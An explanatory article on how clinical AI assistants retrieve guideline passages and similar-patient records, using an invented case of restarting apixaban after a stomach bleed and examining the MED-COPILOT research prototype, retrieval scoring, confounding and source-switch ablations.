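# Evidence inspection and source control in clinical assistants that retrieve guidelines and similar patients

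## Clinical assistants that draw on guidelines and past patients

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient. Drug-interaction alerts and risk calculators are long-standing examples. Some newer tools use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text in response to input, and give it two kinds of evidence: passages from clinical guidelines and records of similar past patients. Some of these tools also let the clinician choose which kind the model receives. It matters which kind influenced the answer, because the two can support opposite recommendations.

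### An invented case

A hypothetical 78-year-old woman has high blood pressure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form in the heart and travel to the brain. Three weeks ago, she was hospitalized for a bleeding stomach ulcer while taking apixaban, an anticoagulant (a drug that slows clotting). The hospital team stopped the drug and treated the ulcer. She has recovered, and her doctor now has to decide whether to restart apixaban to reduce her risk of stroke, although she may bleed again.

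The doctor enters the case into an assistant, which returns a guideline passage and the records of the five most similar past patients. The guideline favours an anticoagulant once the doctor has weighed the patient's stroke risk against her bleeding risk. Four of the five past patients went home without an anticoagulant.

The guideline half of this example follows the real wording of *Atrial fibrillation* (2021), from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England. NICE measures stroke risk with a score called CHA2DS2-VASc. The woman scores 4, with two points for being 75 or older, one for high blood pressure and one for her sex. NICE recommends offering a direct-acting oral anticoagulant, the class that includes apixaban, to people who score 2 or more, "taking into account the risk of bleeding". It tells clinicians to explain that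 the benefit outweighs the bleeding risk for most people, but may not for those who bleed more easily. It also advises against withholding treatment because of age alone. If she stays off the drug because of her bleeding risk, NICE recommends reviewing her stroke and bleeding risks every year.

None of NICE's stroke-prevention recommendations covers restarting treatment after a gastrointestinal bleed. The passage supports treating people like her in general, but her doctor still has to use judgement about restarting after the bleed.

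Other bodies do address it. In the *2023 Guideline for the Diagnosis and Management of Atrial Fibrillation*, the American Heart Association and its partner societies advise that restarting after a major gastrointestinal bleed "may be reasonable" once the team has corrected any reversible cause of the bleeding and then reassessed the long-term benefits and risks with the patient. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC, 2024) is firmer, telling clinicians to aim to restart once they have dealt with the source of the bleeding. It says bleeding risk factors are rarely a reason to withhold the drug, and advises against using bleeding scores to decide whether to start or stop treatment, because doctors who do so may undertreat. NICE does recommend a bleeding score, ORBIT, for assessing the risk, but not as a cut-off for treatment.

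The guideline evidence for this woman therefore depends on which guidelines the assistant can search. Searching only NICE would give her doctor a strong recommendation that does not quite fit the question, while searching the American guideline would give a weak one that does.

### How the evidence reaches the model

A prompt is all the text that a language model receives before it answers. It includes the doctor's question, and the software can add instructions, the patient's history and any evidence it has found.

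If the software adds no evidence to the prompt, the model answers from parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. That knowledge may well cover anticoagulants after a bleed, and it may be correct. But the doctor has no source passage to open and cannot tell whether a recommendation came from the 2021 English guideline, the 2023 American one or a blend of the two.

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software searches a collection for relevant text and adds it to the prompt before the model answers. For the invented patient, it might add NICE's recommendation on anticoagulants and summaries of the five similar patients. Searching past records for those patients is called similar-patient retrieval.

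Both searches commonly use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with related meanings lie close together. A good embedding places a note about a "bleeding gastric ulcer" near one about an "upper GI haemorrhage", while a search for matching words would miss the connection because the two phrases share none.

Retrieval gives the model more information without removing its parametric knowledge. With the NICE passage in the prompt, an answer of "restart apixaban" could draw on the passage, the model's parametric knowledge, or both, and a citation beside the answer does not show which.

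### What each kind of evidence is for

A guideline contains recommendations for a population. A committee reads the studies, weighs benefits against harms and decides how strongly to recommend each action. This strength is part of the recommendation, and different bodies express it differently. In the American Heart Association's *Atrial Fibrillation 2023 Update* (2023), the recommendation on restarting has the grade 2b, B-NR. The "2b" marks a weak recommendation, and "B-NR" means the evidence is of moderate quality and comes from nonrandomized studies.

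NICE uses the verb in a recommendation to show how strong it is. In its advice on using its guidelines, NICE explains that it writes "offer" where there is clear and strong evidence of benefit and "consider" where the benefit is less certain. According to an older methods manual, NICE deliberately chose wording over the labels and symbols of GRADE, a widely used grading system. This makes paraphrase risky. A model that changes "offer" to "consider" weakens the recommendation, and one that omits the clause about bleeding makes it sound less conditional than it is. Either sentence would look fine to a doctor who did not open the original.

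A guideline also has a date, and the overview page for NICE's atrial fibrillation guideline lists its last review as June 2021. On the same page, NICE (2021) reminds clinicians that the recommendations are not mandatory and do not override their responsibility to decide for the individual patient.

A past case shows what clinicians did for one person and, as far as it was recorded, what happened next. It can include details that a general recommendation leaves out, such as kidney disease alongside the ulcer, a second bleed on a lower dose, or a patient's refusal to take the drug. It can also remind a doctor of an option. For example, one of the five similar patients might have had a procedure to close the left atrial appendage, the pouch of the heart where clots most often form. NICE suggests considering this procedure when a patient cannot take anticoagulants.

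A single case cannot show how the same patient would have fared under the other choice. Four out of five patients went home without the drug, but that count is a record of what some doctors did rather than a recommendation, and practice varies a good deal. *Resumption of Direct Oral Anticoagulants After Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Atrial Fibrillation* (Jad Allah, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies of patients in the woman's situation. In one pooled set, 1,547 of 2,837 patients (about 55%) stopped the drug, while in a Romanian hospital's cohort only 29 of 120 did. An assistant searching the Romanian records would probably have shown her doctor mostly patients who restarted it.

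Low treatment rates may also reflect neglect as much as judgement. The consensus paper *Practical guide on left atrial appendage closure for the non-implanting physician* cites a study in which only about half of patients with atrial fibrillation admitted for major bleeding went home with any plan to prevent a stroke. Some of the woman's four matches may have had an untreatable bleeding source, which would make withholding the drug defensible. Others may have left hospital before anyone reconsidered whether to give it. The doctor needs to know the reason for each decision, but a short case summary may not include it.

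Outcomes are just as hard to read. The American guideline cites a pooled analysis of ten cohort studies covering about 4,400 patients who bled while taking an oral anticoagulant:

| What happened afterwards | Restarted | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Another gastrointestinal bleed | 10.1% | 5.3% |
| A clot, including stroke | 6.3% | 10.6% |
| Death from any cause | 21.3% | 31% |

In these figures, patients who restarted had more bleeding but fewer clots and far fewer deaths. Part of this apparent benefit may come from how doctors chose who restarted. *Multidisciplinary Expert Guidance for the Management of Severe Bleeding on Oral Anticoagulation* summarizes a cohort of 948 patients in which those who restarted had half the risk of death. Jad Allah and colleagues, who include the same cohort, caution that doctors there probably took sicker patients off the drug more often. Sicker patients die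 sooner with or without an anticoagulant. Researchers can adjust for some of this across hundreds of patients, but a doctor looking at five cannot.

No randomized trial has settled the matter, and the observational evidence is still changing. Jad Allah and colleagues report no significant increase in repeat bleeding after patients restarted direct-acting drugs as a class (odds ratio 1.09, plausible range 0.77 to 1.53). Rivaroxaban was the exception and was associated with more repeat bleeding, which favours apixaban after a bleed. This finding is useful for this woman's care, and a passage written in 2021 could not have included it.

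The guideline and the past cases in the invented example therefore conflict less than they seem to. NICE's recommendation allows a decision not to treat, and the four untreated patients may have been people for whom that decision was appropriate. The doctor should give the guideline more weight on whether treatment usually helps, and use the cases to consider what might make this patient an exception. It would be a mistake to count the cases as votes against the guideline, but a language model given both in one prompt has no built-in rule against doing so.

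### MED-COPILOT

MED-COPILOT, built by seven researchers at the University of Southern California, is the best-documented assistant that combines guidelines and similar patients, with a separate control for each. Chen, Patil and colleagues (2026) first described it in *MED-COPILOT*, a preprint released in March 2026. They published a revised paper in July in the system demonstrations volume of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language technology. The system takes its guidelines from NICE and the World Health Organization, and its similar patients from a store of real and simulated records. The team has also put a public demonstration online.

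Chen and colleagues argue that most clinical RAG systems retrieve guidelines or other documents and rarely include comparable patients. Researchers have mostly used patient similarity, often in intensive care, to predict outcomes such as death, without having a language model read the matched cases. To combine these approaches, MED-COPILOT puts guidelines and similar patients' cases into one prompt and one interface.

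The team describes MED-COPILOT more cautiously in the July paper than in the March preprint. In March they called it an "interactive clinical decision-support system" and the first unified framework of its kind. In July they called it an "interactive research prototype" and dropped the claim to be first. They also described the retrieved patients as "partial analogs" and warned against treating any of them as a direct precedent for clinical action, which is an appropriate warning for the woman's four matches. Both versions describe a research prototype that is not for use in diagnosis or treatment, so MED-COPILOT is a worked example of a design and does not show what hospitals now use.

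With such a tool, the woman's doctor could ask the same question three times: with the guidelines alone, with the similar patients alone, and with both. Suppose, still inventing, that the answers were "restart", "withhold" and "restart with close monitoring". It would be natural to conclude that the guidelines had won. Whether the doctor could safely conclude that depends on three things:

- **What the control changes.** A source switch includes or excludes a whole kind of evidence, such as all guideline text, from the prompt. The model may still know the guideline from training after the doctor has switched it off.
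- **What the display reveals.** The passages and cases on the screen are those that the search returned. They may or may not be the ones that shaped the answer.
- **What users can detect.** A doctor who sees only the third answer would have to notice how far the four untreated patients had pulled it towards caution. Chen and colleagues have not tested MED-COPILOT with clinicians, so evidence on this point has to come from related tools.

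## How guideline passages and similar patients are retrieved

MED-COPILOT searches guidelines and past patients separately, then combines the results in one prompt. Both searches depend on choices the doctor never sees, such as where to split a guideline into passages and how much weight to give a shared diagnosis. Those choices can determine which recommendation the woman's doctor reads, and whether the closest match is a patient who restarted apixaban or one who did not.

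### Turning guidelines into a graph

The guideline collection holds 118 documents from the World Health Organization (WHO) and 525 from NICE. Together they run to more than 40 million tokens, the words and pieces of words in which language models read text. That is far too much for one prompt, so Chen and colleagues prepare the documents in advance. They use GraphRAG, a form of RAG that searches a network of entities and relations extracted from documents, with summaries of the network's clusters. It works in five steps:

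1. The software cuts each guideline into units that hold a single recommendation, decision step or clinical scenario. It follows the guideline's own headings instead of cutting every few hundred words, and it records the document, section and character positions that each unit came from.
2. It extracts entities from the units (diseases, symptoms, drugs and procedures) and the relations between them, such as indication or contraindication. A program that recognizes medical names does part of this work and a language model does the rest. Standard vocabularies then merge different names for the same thing, so that "AF" and "atrial fibrillation" become one entity.
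3. It groups related entities into clusters, called communities, and gives each one a summary.
4. BioClinicalBERT, a small language model trained on clinical text, turns the units, the summaries and the entity descriptions into embeddings.
5. When the doctor asks a question, the system embeds the question too and looks for nearby guideline text. In parallel, it looks for communities whose relations fit the question, and it returns a ranked list of them.

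The positions recorded in the first step make it possible to add provenance links, which lead from a displayed item back to its source document or record.

A graph should help most when the relevant advice is spread across several guidelines. NICE covers atrial fibrillation in one guideline and acute upper gastrointestinal bleeding in another, and a search for text resembling the doctor's question might return only the first. If the extraction has worked, both guidelines connect to the entity "anticoagulant", and the search can follow that connection from one to the other.

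But converting prose to a graph also loses information. For example, NICE recommends offering a direct-acting anticoagulant to people with atrial fibrillation who score 2 or more for stroke risk, taking their bleeding risk into account. A graph can easily record that the drug is indicated for atrial fibrillation if the score is at least 2. However, Chen and colleagues describe no field for the strength that "offer" conveys, and an instruction to take bleeding risk into account is neither an indication nor a contraindication. NICE also advises against withholding treatment because of age alone. That advice is about which reasons should count, which is hard to represent as a link between two entities.

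The summaries can also lose the guidelines' wording. On MED-COPILOT's question-answering screen, the guideline evidence that a doctor can include consists of summaries. If a summary blends a recommendation that uses "offer" with one that uses "consider", the model may never receive the distinction.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the graph may omit nuances from the original text, and they tell users to read the linked guideline sections when the stakes are high. They add that extraction errors can carry through to the evidence and the answer, but they do not estimate how often this happens. Their tests score the final answers and do not measure how often the search found the right recommendation.

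### A simpler search of NICE guidelines

Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, measured the search itself, using a system with no graph. They downloaded 2,164 documents from NICE in July 2025 and kept the 300 that belonged to its two main guideline series, which average 9,611 words each.

MED-COPILOT's collection has 525 NICE documents, well over the 300 that Lewis and colleagues found in the main series, and its documents average about 62,000 tokens across both organizations. Chen and colleagues do not list the contents, but the collection probably includes other types of NICE guidance, or supporting material such as evidence reviews. A search could then return a committee's discussion of a treatment instead of its recommendation.

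Lewis and colleagues split their guidelines at the main headings. They subdivided passages longer than 600 tokens, with a 50-token overlap so that sentences near a cut kept some context, and merged passages shorter than 200 tokens with their neighbours. This produced 10,195 passages, which the system searches by keyword and by embedding. The keyword method, BM25, scores a passage by the query words it contains, giving more weight to rarer words.

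The system combines the two lists by rank. Each passage earns a score from each list, and the scores add up:

combined score = sum over the lists of w / (k + rank)

Here *w* is the weight of a list and *k* is a constant that limits the advantage of ranking first. Suppose *k* is 60, a common setting, and both lists have a weight of 1. A passage that ranks first in one list and twentieth in the other scores 1/61 + 1/80, or 0.029. A passage that ranks third and fourth scores higher, at 1/63 + 1/64, or 0.031, because the method favors passages that rank well in both lists.

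Finally, a slower model called a reranker reads the question together with each of the 15 leading passages and puts them in a new order. Lewis and colleagues tested the stages on 7,901 questions:

| Search method | Right passage came first | Right passage in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords (BM25) | 48.2% | 88.7% |
| Embeddings (the best single model) | 71.8% | 98.5% |
| Both combined | 69.9% | 98.9% |
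| Both combined, then reranked | 81.0% | 99.1% |

Adding keyword matching to the best embedding model slightly reduced how often the right passage ranked first, and most of the improvement came from the reranker. When the prompt included ten passages, though, the right one was almost always among them.

These scores are probably higher than a doctor would get in practice. A language model wrote each test question from the passage that the search then had to find, so every question had an answer in the collection and was likely to share some of its wording. No passage in NICE's stroke-prevention recommendations answers the question about restarting apixaban. The search would still return the ten nearest passages, and the general recommendation on anticoagulants would presumably rank high among them. The prompt tells the model to reply that it found no relevant guideline when none of the passages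 answers the question, but Lewis and colleagues did not rigorously test whether it does so. They also tested only questions that a single guideline could answer.

Answers to 70 hand-selected questions were then checked. One measure was faithfulness, the extent to which the source text supports the claims in an answer. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, scored 99.5% with retrieved passages and 34.8% without them. A claim can be true without appearing in the NICE text, so the lower score does not mean that two-thirds of the model's unaided claims were false. The comparison is better evidence that retrieval keeps a model's answers close to the source than that it makes them correct.

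Seven clinicians in the UK's National Health Service also rated the answers. They gave GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, 98.7% for accuracy and on average judged one of its 70 answers unsafe. For o4-mini, the figures were 96.6% and three. The unsafe answers were mostly incomplete, such as those that omitted some of the criteria for cancer screening. A faithfulness score cannot detect such omissions, because an answer that recommends an anticoagulant but leaves out the clause about bleeding risk still contains only supported claims.

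Even a system that keeps the original prose can lose meaning that depends on layout. In NICE's thyroid guideline, an instruction to measure a third hormone follows two bullet points, one for adults and one for children, and applies to both. The model that scored faithfulness took the instruction to apply only to children and marked down a correct answer about adults. A program that extracts relations from the same page could make the same mistake and store it in the graph.

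### The patient records

MED-COPILOT's other store holds 36,000 patient records. Half describe intensive care stays and come from MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified records from a hospital in Boston. A simulator called Synthea generated the other half by moving imaginary patients through programmed courses of disease and treatment.

Chen and colleagues convert all the records to SOAP notes, a format doctors commonly use. A SOAP note has a subjective part (what the patient reports), an objective part (examination and test results), an assessment and a plan. The common format makes records easier to compare in a search because layout and phrasing vary less from doctor to doctor. It also removes clues that might have helped a reader tell a simulated patient from a real one.

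Simulated records extend the range of conditions and severities in the store, but Chen and colleagues warn that they may not reproduce the missing entries, irregular timing and untidy combinations of illness found in real records. Chen and colleagues did not measure search performance separately for real and simulated records, so it is unclear whether the search returns simulated patients more or less often than their share of the store would suggest.

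### How a search scores similarity

*DoctorRAG* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combined medical knowledge with similar patients in one prompt before MED-COPILOT did, although its knowledge came from textbooks and exam questions instead of guidelines. The paper gives its scoring formulas in full.

Both formulas use cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. For embeddings *a* and *b*, it is

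cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths as vectors, and dividing by it means that only direction affects the score. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24, the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, and the similarity is 0.96. Two lists that point in exactly the same direction score 1. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which have thousands of numbers.

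For medical knowledge, DoctorRAG first turns each passage into plain statements and tags them with medical concepts, such as codes from the international classification of diseases. It tags the query in the same way. The score of a statement *d* for a query *q* is then

knowledge score(q, d) = cos(q, d) if *q* and *d* share at least one concept, and −∞ otherwise

For a past patient *p*, there is no such condition:

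patient score(q, p) = cos(q, p)

The condition works as a filter. For the invented woman, a statement about anticoagulants after knee surgery might have an embedding similar to the query's, but the filter would exclude it if it carried none of her codes. The filter depends on the quality of the tags, because a single missing code can exclude the most relevant statement in the collection.

The patient search lacks this protection. DoctorRAG embeds only the patient's main complaint or conversation with the doctor. Diagnoses, treatments and details such as age do not affect which records the search selects, though they enter the prompt with the selected records. Two people who describe black stools and dizziness in similar words would score as close matches even if one had atrial fibrillation and the other did not.

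Lu and colleagues support the approach with plots in which patients who have the same disease form visible clusters, which is reasonable evidence that the embeddings capture diagnosis. But a doctor deciding on treatment also needs patients who would respond to the drug in the same way, and a cluster of people with the same disease can include both patients the drug would help and patients it would cause to bleed.

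MED-COPILOT's patient search combines two kinds of similarity. A keyword part compares diagnoses, other illnesses and treatments, while an embedding part compares the general course of the case. A weight, λ (lambda), sets the balance between them. Chen and colleagues tuned λ on 100 cases and then kept it fixed, but they do not give its value or explain what they tuned it to improve. They also do not give the full formula. The March preprint refers readers to an appendix for the mathematics, but the appendices contain a walkthrough of the interface and a diagram of the guideline search. The July paper drops the reference and gives only a description in words.

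The simplest formula that fits the description is

score = λ × keyword similarity + (1 − λ) × embedding similarity

This formula is a reconstruction and the real one may differ, but it shows why the missing value matters. Suppose the search compares the woman with two invented patients. Patient A has atrial fibrillation and high blood pressure and had a bleeding stomach ulcer on apixaban years ago, but the current record concerns a broken hip. Patient B bled from the bowel while taking rivaroxaban, recovered, and returned a few weeks later to discuss restarting. Patient A's record shares more keywords with the woman's, but Patient B's situation is much closer to hers.

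| | Keyword similarity | Embedding similarity | Score if λ = 0.7 | Score if λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.90 | 0.60 | **0.81** | 0.69 |
| Patient B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.61 | **0.75** |

Patient A ranks first when λ is 0.7, and Patient B ranks first when it is 0.3. The order changes at about 0.38. If Patient A went home without an anticoagulant and Patient B restarted one, the choice of λ would determine which treatment the doctor saw beside the closest match.

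The weights within the keyword part also matter. More than 60% of the patients in MIMIC-IV have high blood pressure, so sharing that diagnosis with the woman is much weaker evidence of similarity than sharing a bleed on apixaban. BM25 accounts for this by giving rare words more weight. Chen and colleagues describe their keyword matching as clinically weighted, but they do not publish these weights either.

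### Is there a standard for patient similarity?

The obvious way to choose λ would be to test different values against pairs of patients that experts had already judged similar. Both versions of the MED-COPILOT paper state that no gold-standard dataset exists for assessing this kind of search, but both also cite *A large-scale dataset of patient summaries for retrieval-based clinical decision support systems* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2023), which presents a dataset built for that purpose.

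The PMC-Patients dataset contains about 167,000 patient summaries from published articles, mostly case reports. It labels 293,000 pairs of patients as similar. Zhao and colleagues inferred these labels from citations because paying experts to judge that many pairs would cost too much. Patients in the same article count as highly similar, and patients in different articles count as moderately similar if one article cites the other.

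Human annotators compared more than 3,000 pairs of patients on their features, outcomes, and treatments or other exposures, and judged almost all of the labelled pairs to be similar. But the labels must miss many similar patients. Doctors on different continents can describe nearly identical patients without citing each other, and PMC-Patients would not label those patients as similar. On average, it records fewer than two similar patients for each of its 167,000 patients.

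PMC-Patients also covers a different population from MED-COPILOT's store. Authors tend to write up unusual cases, and the most common conditions in the dataset are mostly cancers. PMC-Patients can't serve as a gold standard for a search of intensive-care records because its labels are too incomplete and its patients too unusual. Zhao and colleagues call MIMIC unsuitable for evaluating such searches because it covers only intensive care and has no similarity labels.

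Chen and colleagues are therefore right in the strict sense, but the lack of a perfect standard did not prevent them from using an imperfect one. They could have run their formula on PMC-Patients to see whether the mixture beat either part alone, and at which λ. Zhao and colleagues had already tested several searches on the dataset, using a measure on which 1 means that a labelled match always came first:

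| Search method | Score |
|---|---|
| General-purpose embedding model, used as supplied | 0.16 |
| Biomedical embedding model, used as supplied | 0.14 |
| Best embedding model trained on the dataset | 0.21 |
| Keywords (BM25) | 0.23 |
| Keywords combined with two trained embedding models | 0.28 |

The combination performed best, which supports MED-COPILOT's mixing of the two approaches. The weak results of the embedding models used without further training are less encouraging, because Chen and colleagues do not mention training one to match patients. Keywords alone beat every embedding model here but came last by a wide margin in the tests by Lewis and colleagues, so a design that works for guidelines may not work for patients.

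All the scores are low, partly because of the missing labels. The best search filled 7% of its top ten places with labelled matches. Even a perfect search could fill no more than about 27%, because the test patients have only 2.7 labelled matches each on average.

Outcomes are one of the three aspects that the annotators judged, but the woman's outcome hasn't happened yet. A search can match her illnesses and past treatments, but even with better labels it cannot match her outcome, which is what her doctor most wants to know.

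### What a similar patient cannot show

Suppose the search did return the five past patients who most resembled the woman, and four of them went home without an anticoagulant. That count would still be weak evidence, even about what doctors usually do. In the pooled studies of such patients, about 55% stopped the drug. If five patients were drawn at random from a group like that, four or more would be untreated about a quarter of the time.

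It is even weaker as evidence about what works, because doctors choose treatments for reasons that also affect outcomes. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. The invented figures below describe 200 patients, half of them frail, who bled while taking an anticoagulant. In this example, restarting the drug has no effect on the risk of death.

| | Restarted | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Sturdier patients | 8 of 80 died (10%) | 2 of 20 died (10%) |
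| Frail patients | 8 of 20 died (40%) | 32 of 80 died (40%) |
| All patients | 16 of 100 died (16%) | 34 of 100 died (34%) |

Within each group, the death rate is the same with or without the drug, but in the bottom row, patients who restarted it appear to have less than half the risk of death. The difference arises entirely because doctors mostly restarted the drug in sturdier patients, who were less likely to die anyway.

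A similar-patient search can reduce this problem if it matches on frailty and the records describe it. But frailty often shows in how a patient walks into the room, and a note may not mention it. Five records are also too few to adjust for whatever differences remain.

MED-COPILOT's real records describe intensive care, which creates another difficulty. The woman is at home, three weeks after her bleed, deciding about treatment for the coming years. An intensive-care patient with the same diagnoses may well be actively bleeding, which would make it right to stop the anticoagulant. A doctor might restart it a month later, but the record of one stay would end before then. The search could therefore find a patient with the right diagnoses whose plan was for managing an active bleed, not for long-term treatment.

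The records also reflect one hospital's practices, and some may be out of date. MIMIC-IV includes admissions from as early as 2008, several years before US regulators approved apixaban for atrial fibrillation, so patients from that period could not have restarted the drug.

Simulated patients have no real outcomes. If a Synthea patient has a stroke after stopping an anticoagulant, the program gave that event some probability. The record reflects the program designers' assumptions about the disease and adds no evidence about whether those assumptions are right. When the programmed treatment follows a guideline, the same advice can reach the model twice, once as a guideline and once as a similar patient. The patient record would then appear to support the guideline independently, even though its treatment was based on that guideline.

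Published cases have a different bias, because doctors are more likely to write up a treatment that worked. Zhao and colleagues mention this bias and see some benefit in it, since it draws attention to promising options. Their own examples suggest a better use for individual cases. When they searched PMC-Patients for matches to a woman with atrial fibrillation, a past clot in a deep vein and signs of an infected bile duct, one result was a patient who had bled into the bile duct. The woman's description didn't mention blood thinners, but given her history she was probably taking them, so the match was a useful reminder to check for bleeding. A single case can work well as a reminder because the doctor only needs to know that something is possible, not how often it happens.

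### Groups of similar patients, and the tools in use

Commercial tools more often summarize many similar patients than show a few individual records. The largest example is Best Care Choices for My Patient, a tool from Epic, whose record-keeping software is common in American hospitals. It shows a doctor how similar patients responded to the treatments under consideration. The tool uses Epic's research database, Cosmos, which combines the records of 310 million patients from 2,334 hospitals and about 52,000 clinics, according to Epic's web page *Cosmos*.

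Having this many patients largely solves the problem of chance but does not reduce confounding. If the invented table had 200,000 patients instead of 200, the bottom row would still show 16% and 34%, and the gap would look more convincing. To remove the confounding, the tool would have to compare frail patients with other frail patients, using whatever signs of frailty the records contain. Epic's overview does not explain how Best Care Choices adjusts for the reasons behind each treatment. Yet in an undated brochure, Epic promises to show "what's worked best for similar patients", which is a claim about cause and effect.

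Epic's own researchers are more careful. In *Once daily antihypertensive dosing associated with better blood pressure control*, a study of blood pressure drugs that used Cosmos data, they caution that the associations reflect what doctors prescribed and that no one confirmed patients took the drugs. The same limit would apply to the woman, because a record can show that a doctor prescribed apixaban again, but not whether the patient was too frightened by the first bleed to take it.

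Best Care Choices took several years to reach clinics. Epic's *‘Best Care’ Will Use Real-World Data from Cosmos for Clinical Decision Support* (2022) announced a pilot that would start with high blood pressure, at first outside the doctor's normal workflow. TechTarget reports that 60 organizations were using the tool as early adopters by Epic's 2026 user meeting. Some had found that the most common drug for a condition was not the best one for a certain type of patient. If that remains true after adjustment for confounding, it would be a good reason to look at outcomes as well as what most doctors prescribed.

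A second Epic tool, Look-Alikes, connects doctors treating rare or puzzling conditions with colleagues instead of giving them a statistic. Allegheny Health Network says a doctor enters the patient's unusual symptoms, other health indicators, allergies and demographic details, and the tool finds doctors who are treating similar patients. The doctors can then contact each other. Becker's Hospital Review's *Allegheny Health Network turns to Epic's "Look-Alikes" tool* reports that Allegheny, a Pittsburgh hospital group, adopted it to speed up the diagnosis of rare diseases. Salem Health made it available in December 2024 and enrolled its clinicians by default, according to Clarke's (2024) staff announcement, *New Epic search tool connects providers caring for rare conditions*. A colleague can explain why a patient did not restart a drug, which avoids one of the main weaknesses of a case summary.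 The woman's situation is too common for Look-Alikes, though such an explanation would certainly help her doctor.

Atropos Health, a company that grew out of a consultation service at Stanford, offers something closer to a small research study. A clinician asks a question, such as whether patients over 75 do better if they restart apixaban after an ulcer bleed. The company defines the group, treatments and outcome, analyses a large set of de-identified records and returns a written report. The analysis can match patients who restarted the drug with patients of similar age and illnesses who did not. In the invented table, matching on frailty would remove the false benefit. However, the analysis cannot match patients on anything missing from the records, such as an impression that no one wrote down.

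Epic is also connecting Cosmos to language models. At its 2025 user meeting, it presented Art, an assistant for clinicians that can use Cosmos to identify patients with similar conditions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic unveils AI solutions for clinicians, patients and RCM*. *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Ochsner Health in Louisiana became the first organization to use Epic's new tool for outpatient visits, which uses AI to draw insights from patient records. Similar-patient evidence has therefore reached ordinary clinics, mainly as group summaries and introductions to colleagues. MED-COPILOT's combination of individual matched records and guideline text remains a research design.

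## What happens when a clinician switches a source on or off

MED-COPILOT searches for guidelines and similar patients, and displays the results, before the clinician uses the source switches. Switching off the guidelines only keeps their text out of the prompt. The search results stay the same, and the clinician can still read them.

### From the case to the answer

Chen and colleagues describe a session that runs in this order:

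1. The doctor enters the case and locks it.
2. The system searches the patient store and the guideline graph in parallel.
3. The doctor reviews the closest patient match and the guideline summaries.
4. The doctor chooses whether the model will receive the similar patients, the guideline summaries or both.
5. The software builds a prompt from the locked case, the chosen evidence and the doctor's question.
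6. The language model answers.

Locking presumably keeps the case description the same, which makes answers under different settings easier to compare. If the doctor reworded the case between two questions, a new answer might come from the rewording rather than from switching the source on or off.

Each source has its own control, but Chen and colleagues list only the three settings with at least one source on. A setting with both off would be useful because the doctor could see what the model recommends from its training alone and compare the other answers with that.

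### The prompt under each setting

Chen and colleagues have not published the wording of their prompt, but Lu and colleagues published theirs for DoctorRAG. Their template for diagnosis gives the patient's symptoms, then puts the medical knowledge and the similar patients under one heading, "Relevant Information". It ends with a request for the most likely disease based on the information above.

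The invented prompt below adapts that template to the woman's case and gives each kind of evidence its own label.

| Text in the prompt | Guidelines only | Patients only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Patient:** Woman, 78, with atrial fibrillation and high blood pressure. Bled from a stomach ulcer three weeks ago while taking apixaban. The hospital team treated the ulcer and stopped the drug. She has recovered. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
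| **Guideline summary:** Offer a direct-acting oral anticoagulant if the stroke score is 2 or more, taking bleeding risk into account. Do not withhold it because of age alone. | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| **Similar patients:** Five patients with atrial fibrillation who bled while taking an anticoagulant. Four went home without one. One restarted. | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| **Question:** Based on the information above, should she restart apixaban? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

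When only the similar patients are switched on, the prompt contains no recommendation, just four discharges without an anticoagulant and one with. A model told to base its answer on that information might be more likely to recommend withholding the drug. When both sources are on, neither the prompt nor DoctorRAG's template contains an instruction about which should count for more. If a developer added a sentence telling the model to give recommendations more weight than individual cases, the same switch settings might produce different answers, and the doctor would have no way of knowing why.

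### What a switch leaves in place

NICE publishes its guidelines online, so most large models have probably learned them in training. If a clinician switches the guideline source off, the model might still recommend an anticoagulant in wording close to NICE's.

An answer that stays the same when a source is switched off is hard to interpret. Suppose the assistant recommends restarting apixaban whether the guidelines are on or off. The guideline passage may have had no influence, or the model may have learned the same recommendation in training. A developer could tell the model to use only the evidence in the prompt, but the model may follow that instruction imperfectly, and it would still have what it learned in training.

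Guideline advice can also enter through the similar patients, because their treatment, real or simulated, may have followed the guideline that the doctor switched off.

A changed answer is more informative but can still mislead. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so they can answer the same prompt differently. A doctor who asks once with the source on and once with it off could mistake this variation for the effect of the switch. Asking several times under each setting would help, but few doctors have the time.

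Chat tools often keep the previous conversation in the prompt, so a guideline quoted in an earlier answer would still be there after the doctor switched the guidelines off. Chen and colleagues mention only the case, the evidence and the question in MED-COPILOT's prompt, so it may well leave out earlier answers.

As Chen and colleagues describe them, the switches also control whole kinds of evidence, not single items. Suppose the doctor finds that one of the four untreated patients had an inoperable bowel cancer that kept bleeding. That record is a poor guide to a woman whose ulcer has healed, but the doctor can keep it from the model only by removing all five patients, including the one who restarted. The doctor also can't keep the real patients and drop the simulated ones, or keep NICE and drop the World Health Organization. Estimating how much one record affected an answer requires context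 attribution, a family of methods that measure how much each part of a prompt influenced the answer.

### What each source adds on exam questions

Chen and colleagues ran all four combinations of the switches, including neither, on sets of exam questions. Researchers call this kind of experiment, which adds or removes parts of a system to see what each contributes, an ablation. The model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. MMLU-clinical is the clinical part of MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. The scores are the proportion of correct answers:

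| Evidence in the prompt | MedQA | MMLU-clinical |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.846 | 0.868 |
| Similar patients | 0.851 | 0.914 |
| Guidelines | 0.870 | 0.952 |
| Both | 0.912 | 0.971 |

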